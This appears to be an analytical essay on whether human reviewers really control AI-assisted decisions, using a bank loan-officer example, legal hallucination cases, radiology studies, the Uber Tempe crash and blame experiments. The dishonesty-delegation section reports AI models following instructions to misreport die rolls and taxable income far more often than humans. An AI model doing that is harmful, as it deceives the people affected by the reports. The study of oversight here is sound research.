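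The first well-known case of lawyers filing material fabricated by AI was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers and their firm in June 2023. Almost all lawyers have probably known of the risk since then. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records court decisions from around the world that deal with such material, including who filed it and the penalty. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

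Many of these cases involve people without a lawyer, who have no professional licence to lose. About 40% of the 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June 2026 (roughly 420) involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Some lawyers failed to check even after a court had caught them. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for a US campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations did not exist and removed the quotation marks. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. These lawyers were more accountable than ever when they wrote their corrections. They may have been defending a position they had already taken, as Lerner and Tetlock would predict, or they may have been in a hurry.

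Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors anyway. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but fined only the other two. The court could question the local lawyer because his name was on the brief, but being answerable had not given him time to read the citations.

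Penalties can be substantial. Law Times reported in June 2026 that a lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations was ordered to pay Ontario's law society $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest order of its kind in Canada (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

We cannot conclude from the count of filings with invented citations that sanctions do not work, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Suppose they prepared 10,000 one year and 2% contained an invented citation, which makes 200 bad filings. If they prepared 100,000 the next year and the rate fell to 0.5%, there would be 500 bad filings, more than twice as many, even though the error rate was a quarter of what it had been.

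For the same reason, the recent fall in cases does not show that sanctions are working. The database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. Some of it may also be temporary, because cases take time to reach the database. The database now lists 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on 29 December 2025. More than 200 older cases seem to have been added since, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

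*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of its 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not establish comparative error rates, so the gap does not show that professional accountability works. Lawyers may use AI less often, use better tools that invent fewer citations, or get caught less often.

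Researchers could estimate how often filings cite invented authorities by checking a random sample of all filings, including those nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a much larger audit of this kind in science, which covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and put the number of invented references in 2025 at about 147,000. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Courts could compare samples from before and after the change, in Florida and in states without such a rule, which would give a fair idea of whether personal certification makes lawyers check.

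The legal cases so far suggest only that personal liability, a famous warning and an easy check are not enough to make every lawyer look up every citation. The bank should expect less checking from its officer, because an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for a false citation, while nobody has a similar reason to look for an unread letter.

### A trial that would settle the question

Better experiments are possible. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Twenty used novices. The changes researchers tried, such as adding explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

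A useful trial would randomly assign working loan officers to three groups. The first would carry on as before. The bank would tell the second group that it will judge them on any wrong decisions it discovers. Officers in the third would have to explain ten randomly chosen decisions a month to an experienced lender from another department, whose opinion of the model they do not know. Half of each group would review 90 files a day and the other half 150, because the effect of accountability may disappear when there is no time to check.

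Each week, every officer would receive two old files mixed in with the real work, one with a wrong score and one with a correct score. The researchers would count how many wrong scores the officers caught and how many correct ones they left alone. They would also record how often officers opened the letters, to find out whether any improvement came from checking or only from disagreeing more.

The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose officers normally catch 40% of wrong scores and accountability raises this to 55%. If every result were independent, researchers would need about 170 wrong scores per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But one officer's results tend to resemble one another, which could roughly double the number to about 360 per group, or 30 officers for 12 weeks. Testing three kinds of accountability at two workloads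 would require six groups, or 180 officers, so several banks would probably have to take part.

Advocates of named ownership would have good evidence for their main claim if officers who had to explain their decisions caught more wrong scores at both workloads, without rejecting more correct ones. If the benefit appeared only at 90 files a day, a bank would have to limit caseloads before it could expect much from naming an owner.

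## Whether a reviewer can control decisions at working speed and volume

An officer who expects to answer for every refusal, and wants to get each one right, may still have little control over them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, people can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it, they know what that action is and when to take it, they can carry it out, and they want to.

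### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues call the first condition causal power, the power to change the outcome. A person who can only watch the system lacks it, and so does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The loan officer can override a refusal, so he seems to have this power. He would lose it if a supervisor routinely reversed his overrides.

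He also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. He has to know that the model cannot read letters and what this applicant's letter says, though his knowledge need not be perfect. People sometimes choose not to learn such things. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. Chan found that people avoid examining an AI's reasons when doing so causes moral discomfort.

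Self-control, the third condition, includes being able to stay focused on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. An officer on his 220th file of the day may have the same problem, however conscientious he is.

Finally, the person must have fitting intentions, which here means wanting to catch wrong decisions. An officer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a competing aim. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon also found that organisations may have to pay more to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If the model is wrong in one file out of 100 instead of one in 20, the reward for finding an error has to cover reading five times as many files.

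Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a bank that takes away the officer's reading time also weakens its grounds for blaming him. An override button can give him lasting causal power, but he still needs time and attention for each file.

### How many errors a day's work can catch

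Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the officer has 450 minutes a day for 300 cases and the model gets 5% of them wrong, or 15 cases. If he reviews every case, he has 90 seconds for each. At that speed he might catch 30% of the errors, so on an average day he would catch 4.5 and miss 10.5.

He could instead spend 7.5 minutes on each of the 60 riskiest cases and let the other 240 through unread. Suppose those 60 contain nine of the 15 errors and he catches 80% of them. He would miss 1.8 errors in the files he reads and six in the files he doesn't, or 7.8 in total. To match that by reviewing every file, he would have to catch 48% of the errors at 90 seconds a file.

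A hurried reviewer can also create errors. The model is right in 285 of the 300 cases. If the officer wrongly reverses 2% of those, he adds 5.7 errors, more than the 4.5 he removes. If he reads only the 60 riskiest cases, the model is right in 51 of them, and wrongly reversing 2% of those adds about one error.

The table shows what happens if volume doubles while the reviewer's hours stay the same, or if the risk ranking is no better than chance. It counts only the model errors he misses. It assumes he catches 15% of errors when he has 45 seconds per file, and that the 60 riskiest files still contain nine errors when the ranking is good.

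| Situation | Errors | Missed if he reviews every case | Missed if he reads the riskiest 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, good ranking | 15 | 10.5 | 7.8 |
| 300 cases, ranking no better than chance | 15 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| 600 cases, good ranking | 30 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| 600 cases, ranking no better than chance | 30 | 25.5 | 27.6 |

When volume doubles under a good ranking, the reviewer still catches 4.5 or 7.2 errors, depending on the plan, and misses all 15 extra errors. He could instead read the riskiest 120 files for 3.75 minutes each. Those files would contain 18 errors, so he would do better if he still caught more than 40% of them at that speed. But however he divides his 450 minutes, he has less control over 600 cases than over 300.

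Reading only the riskiest files works only if the files are ranked well. With 300 cases, reading the top 60 beats reviewing everything only if they contain more than about 5.6 of the 15 errors. A ranking based on the model's own confidence could do worse than chance, since it would ignore the letters. To check its ranking, the bank would need to have someone read some low-ranked files too. Six a day, chosen at random from the other 240, would take 45 minutes to read. They would contain only about three errors over 20 working days, so the bank would need several months to learn much about its ranking.

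### Working against the clock

The catch rates in this example are guesses, but experiments give some idea of how people review AI output in a hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to play doctors and follow a set of rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation before deciding, and others saw them after giving their own first answer.

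In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some under pressure from a timer to finish each puzzle and some not. Under time pressure, people overrelied on the AI more often when they saw its advice first, and they also worked faster. This difference did not appear without time pressure. The 30-second limit in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment was also harmful.

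The smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the timer on and off. Its results were mixed, but people who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the pressure ended. If loan officers are similar, those rushed through a busy month may not return to their old habits when the queue shortens.

Some people also over-relied on the AI more than others, and those who did so in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Only those who over-relied less were more accurate with a mix of AI help than people working alone or the AI by itself. The participants were laypeople solving invented puzzles, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a bank. But a bank that measured only its officers' average performance could miss that some add a lot and others almost nothing.

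Habit may add to the effect of time pressure. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people come to rely more on tools that give direct answers, and then miss even obvious errors. He argues that productivity targets make this reliance reasonable from the employee's point of view.

### Recommendations that come with reasons

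AI advice can change experienced people's decisions even in an experiment that does not hurry them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. One group worked without AI, another saw a recommendation to accept or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

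Evaluators with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with its recommendations than those without it. This probably means 19 percentage points, because Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, reports agreement of about 75% with AI and 54% without it. A relative rise of 19% from 54% would reach only 64%. The AI therefore seems to have changed about one decision in five.

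Some of those changes were improvements. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and the rationales brought no further benefit. A newer version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports that recommendations brought decisions closer to those of an expert panel only when they came without rationales. The rationales made evaluators particularly likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more proposals that the experts would have advanced.

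This pattern is bad for a lender, because few of the applicants it wrongly refuses will complain. A fluent paragraph about an applicant's unstable income could make the officer less likely to open the letter explaining that income. Making the paragraph less persuasive may not help much. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which explanations, persuasive or not, did not meaningfully improve accuracy over a prediction alone. There were also signs that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

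### Faulty work that passes its tests

Reviewers increasingly have to judge finished work from AI agents, which plan and carry out whole tasks. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

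Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. A bank that asked its officers how sure they were would therefore learn little about which files to recheck.

Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Part of the difference may be the time needed to repair a defect after finding it, so we cannot conclude that five more minutes would have been enough on the other tasks. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62%) than when they failed (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by visible activity could therefore reward those who resolve fewer defects.

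Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failed checks, participants caught 12 out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 out of 11. The second group is tiny, but the difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty. At the bank, the officer might see a hundred correct scores between errors.

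Advanced programmers also resolved more silent defects than beginners (57% against 17%), while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

These results make the 80% catch rate in the bank example look optimistic. If the officer caught only 39% of the nine errors in the riskiest files, he would miss about 11.5 errors in total, more than the 10.5 estimated for reviewing everything quickly. But the results come from programming, which is a different task, and the officer's quick reviews might also be worse than assumed. A bank would have to measure both catch rates before choosing between the plans.

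### What an override rate can show

Human review seems to work much better in radiology. Researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital system, studied 32,501 scans that both an AI system and radiologists had checked for blood clots in the lungs. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reports that the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Specialists reviewed the disagreements and found that the radiologists were right in 88.7% of them and the AI in the rest. Radiologists found clots that the AI had missed in 483 cases, 15% of all those with clots.

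The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites these figures as evidence for putting experienced people in charge of AI. The radiologists were valuable, since hundreds of patients might have gone undiagnosed without them. But the specialists examined only the disagreements, so the figures leave out any clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed. If 0.5% of the roughly 31,800 agreed readings were wrong, there would be about 160 more errors. The radiologists also read the scans themselves, whereas the loan officer often sees little more than a score.

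The share of outputs that a reviewer overrides depends on how often the AI is wrong (e), what share of its errors the reviewer catches (c), and what share of its correct answers the reviewer wrongly overturns (f):

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same rate.

| Reviewer | AI wrong (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct answers overturned (f) | Override rate |
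|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good model | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Inattentive, with a poor model | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Overrides files at random | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The inattentive reviewer is right every time he overrides the AI, but he misses 90% of its errors. A low override rate and a perfect record on overrides therefore do not prove that the review is good. A low rate does not prove rubber-stamping either, because the careful reviewer has the same rate. The bank also needs to know how many errors remain in the files where the officer agreed with the model, which it can estimate from the random sample that goes to a second lender.

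A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 scans from before and after another hospital system introduced AI. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or become less willing to question it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that fear of liability for a missed clot could have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI.

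Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but a scan is only one of many things that affect whether a patient survives. The number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show whether radiologists looked at each scan for as long as before.

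The study also recorded how often radiologists moved their cursor over the AI's alerts to inspect them. When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts agreed with it in 81% of cases, as did those who did it for 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was examining its findings closely. A manager who looked only at override rates could not distinguish the two groups.

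### When output grows faster than reading time

In software, there is already too much code for a person to read every line in review. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

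Suppose it took half an hour in 2024 to read the code that one engineer produced in a day. At the same speed, 45 times as much code would take 22.5 hours. No engineer can read that much in a day, so a company in this position has to decide which changes people will read closely and what evidence will be sufficient for the rest. The bank faces the same choice on a smaller scale when it lets 240 files through unread. The amount of code is a poor measure of risk, because a thousand lines of routine tests may need less attention than ten lines that control access to customer data. Oversight becomes harder still when many agents work together.

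### When a score is in effect the decision

European law limits how far a lender can leave such decisions to software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

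In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one company computes a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

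The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the applicant could be left unprotected, because the agency would deny making a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

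The Court looked at the score's practical influence rather than at who formally made the decision. The ruling does not directly settle the case of a bank that runs a model itself and has an officer confirm each result, but similar reasoning would make it risky for the bank to rely on an officer who almost always agrees. Guidance from EU data protection authorities had already rejected token human involvement. The ruling does not bind British courts, but a similar question arises under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, where it matters whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement".

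The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Frequent agreement, like a low override rate, is weak evidence, because a careful officer will usually agree with an accurate model. A bank could test the score's influence more directly by giving two groups of officers the same old files with different scores attached. If their decisions followed the scores even when the letters supported the opposite decision, it would be hard to argue that the officers were deciding.

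This is a problem for the plan to read only the riskiest files. In the example, that plan catches more errors than a quick look at everything, but any refusals among the 240 unread files would be solely automated decisions. A bank worried about Article 22 might therefore prefer to have officers spend 90 seconds on every file, even though they would miss more errors and the review might still be too slight to count as human involvement. The bank could avoid much of this conflict by having officers read all the refusals and leaving only approvals unread, if it had enough officers.

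If a lender automates a refusal under an exception for contracts or consent, the applicant must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Whoever handles her challenge needs the same power, knowledge, attention and intentions as the original reviewer, but has far fewer cases. If the bank receives two complaints a month about unread letters, someone could spend a whole morning on each. The other 58 applicants it wrongly refused that month would get no such review unless the bank looked for them.

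## Whether blame falls on the people who had control

When an applicant's complaint succeeds, the bank has to decide who was at fault. The officer's name is on the refusal, and it is easy to explain that he did not read the letter. The head of credit's decision to send him 300 files a day affected far more applicants but takes longer to explain. A policy may name her as the owner, but managers, journalists and courts can still blame the officer.

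### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared people in the officer's position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control.

One of her cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blockage accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They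 concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the designers had decided what the operators could see. Managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

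Elish does not claim that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction had been patients' complaints of pain. Her comparison suggests that operators are most at risk of blame when an accident becomes news immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

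### The death in Tempe

Both conditions applied in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he might seek charges against Vasquez.

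A year later, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A law professor quoted in Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019) cautioned that the decision did not exonerate Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

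The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because of her personal phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone had streamed a video throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed this account, saying she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

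But they also found that Uber had removed or weakened other safeguards.

| Uber's decision before the crash | Effect | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Built software that did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk | The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian | The software allows for such crossings |
| Delayed emergency braking by one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms | The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and alerted Vasquez with 0.2 seconds left | Uber phased out the delay |
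| Switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | The car lost a system that might have prevented the crash or reduced its force | Volvo's system stays on |
| Cut the crew from two operators to one, about five months earlier | Vasquez had more to do and no colleague to notice that she was looking down | Uber restored the second operator |
| Rarely reviewed video of its operators | Supervisors missed chances to discover phone use | A camera system alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away |

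The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by the state. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan, and it had added the job of safety manager to the duties of its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management.

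Vasquez is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could have stopped the car, and if she was watching a show, that was her choice. But the investigators noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and that Uber had not done enough about this risk. The managers who removed the second operator had months to consider the consequences, far longer than the seconds Vasquez had. She deserved some of the blame, but she was convicted of a crime and prosecutors never charged the company. One likely reason is that a driver looking at a phone is easier to prove than criminal negligence by a company's managers.

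### Blame in AI-human teams

Experiments at the University of Melbourne suggest that a person can attract blame just by working with an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to read about a two-member team that processed loans. The team was either a person and an AI system or two people. In the scenario, an internal investigation found that the team had made an error, but participants did not learn which member had caused it.

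Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the person the scenario focused on. In some versions participants imagined being that person, and in others they judged another employee.

| Study | People | Error | Person judged | Teammate was an AI | Teammate was human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
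| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified records and unaffordable loans | Other | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | (same study) | Wrong file numbers, causing overtime | Other | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Unaffordable loans | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Other | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | (same study) | Discriminatory lending | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

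Participants always assigned the person more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points. (The 14 comes from the paper's summary of the falsification scenario. Its detailed results give 13.2, which fits the rest of the analysis better.) The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified records. It also appeared when participants judged themselves, even though they might have been expected to blame the AI.

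Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how freely each team member seems able to choose and act. An AI works within limits that people set, so its human teammate looks like the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. In the second study, participants rated the person as more autonomous relative to an AI teammate than relative to a human one. This statistically accounted for about 5.3 points of an average difference of 12.2. Two other explanations failed because the effect did not depend on whether people felt that AI threatened their self-worth, or on how much of a mind they thought the teammate had.

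The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at best. Participants rated autonomy after dividing responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the blame they had already assigned. More than half of the effect also remained unexplained.

The studies are also limited because the participants were online volunteers imagining a bank, with no job or colleague at risk. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. However, they found the effect four times and published their data.

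Participants may also not have been making a mistake. If software cannot deserve blame, as Porter and colleagues hold, a person might reasonably receive more of it than they would when working with a human colleague. The bigger problem for the bank is that participants could not assign responsibility to a manager or a supplier, so the experiments cannot show whether people would blame the officer instead of the head of credit. They do suggest that if an investigation looks only at the officer and the model, the officer will receive more blame than he would if he had worked with a human colleague.

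### Using AI to keep a distance from wrongdoing

Other experiments have found people using AI to avoid feeling responsible. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty in which people roll a die in private and report the result. Participants made ten reports and earned one cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying.

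In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half used it, and they behaved much like the participants who had to delegate.

| How people reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the results themselves | 95% |
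| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how uncomfortable people feel about cheating. Someone who writes "if the roll is two, report six" has to recognise that they are ordering a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell when people had to write explicit rules, a result the researchers had not expected.

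People were not much more willing to ask AI for dishonesty than to ask another person. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, with no significant difference between those for a machine and those for a person. In a later task, people reported income that was taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

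The larger difference was in how often human and AI agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to each user's instructions.

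The stakes were a few cents, and nobody questioned participants about their reports afterwards. But the researchers preregistered the studies, and participants made real choices for money, so these experiments are better evidence of behaviour than the Melbourne scenarios.

At the bank, the head of credit would probably never write a rule that refuses people who left work to care for a parent. But she might well tell the supplier to minimise defaults and get a model that refuses those people. A broad target can spare her an uncomfortable decision even if she intends no harm. In an experiment with real loans, Alex Chan found that people were similarly reluctant to look at an AI's reasons when doing so was morally uncomfortable.

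### Why both findings can hold

Köbis and colleagues studied what people do before anything has gone wrong, when a machine makes it easier to ask for a result without thinking about how to achieve it. Nyilasy and colleagues studied how people divide blame after they learn of an error.

The studies also differed in people's roles. Participants in the die-roll experiments gave the machine its instructions, while those in the Melbourne scenarios judged someone who worked beside it. In an organisation, different people often instruct the AI and work beside it. The head of credit could set the target and feel little responsibility for the refusals that follow, and the officer could then be blamed because he was closest to the model. Neither team tested this combination, but it could create a moral crumple zone without anyone planning to make the officer a scapegoat.

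One reason for optimism is that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, as Köbis and colleagues point out. A manager can more easily deny having hinted at something in conversation than having moved a dial in software that kept a record.

### Whom organisations expect to blame

Surveys in 2026 found little agreement about who should answer when AI goes wrong. Managers in a Wharton study said it was unclear who was responsible (Bramwell, 2026, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*). Healthcare leaders were similarly divided (Pennic, 2026, *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can’t Agree Who Is Responsible*), as were British businesses (Moore, 2026, *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*).

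Respondents who did pick someone often chose a technology executive. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports a survey by the communications company 8x8 in which 52% of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for errors by AI agents, even when someone else had control. IBM (2026) found that two-thirds of the chief information and chief technology officers it surveyed said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM's full survey covered 2,000 technology executives worldwide (Davison, 2026, *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*).

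Appointing a chief AI officer does not necessarily solve the problem. A study reported in *Chief AI Officers are now a common sight in businesses* (Hale, 2026) found that these officers often have little real power.

8x8, IBM and ABBYY all sell technology to businesses, and executives have a reason to deny having control over something they may be blamed for. The surveys also measured what people expect, which may differ from what happens after an accident. Still, the surveys suggest that a moral crumple zone can form high up in an organisation as well as at the front line. Seniority alone does not give a chief information officer control over how many files a loan officer reviews.

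### What misplaced blame does

Blaming the wrong person can leave the cause of an error in place. If Uber had responded to the crash only by dismissing Vasquez, the next operator would have sat alone in a car whose software was still not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Blame can also stop people from reporting errors. Nyilasy and colleagues warn of scapegoating and poor learning from failures, although they did not measure whether participants would report errors. Dekker provides more direct evidence, describing a fall in incident reports after prosecutors charged air traffic controllers, but that case did not involve AI.

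If officers report fewer mistakes, the bank could miss a pattern in them. Suppose that the bank wrongly refuses 60 applicants a month, a quarter of them because of career breaks, and that officers notice and report 20 of the 60. On average, five of those reports would mention a career break, and somebody would probably see the connection. If the bank then disciplines an officer for a mistake that his workload made likely, and reports fall to four a month, on average only one would mention a career break, and it would look like an isolated error.

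Misplaced blame also makes ownership unattractive. Before agreeing to answer for the applications a model refuses, a careful candidate for head of credit would ask whether she could hire officers or suspend the model. If she could do neither, she would be wise to decline, and the bank might end up with someone who wanted the title and asked fewer questions. Experts in TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) likewise argue that heads of information security must have authority that matches their accountability. If no qualified person will accept a role, the board can infer that it probably lacks the necessary powers.

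### Moving blame towards control

A written policy can help by requiring any investigation to start with the people who set the conditions. Before judging the officer, the bank would have to establish how many files he had, who chose that number and whether anyone had objected. The reasonable-steps test similarly focuses on what a senior manager did with the powers she had. But a policy can also protect the organisation at the expense of its staff. Uber had a rule against using phones, buried in a larger booklet that operators did not individually acknowledge. The rule made Vasquez's conduct a clear violation, but supervisors who rarely watched the video could not enforce it.

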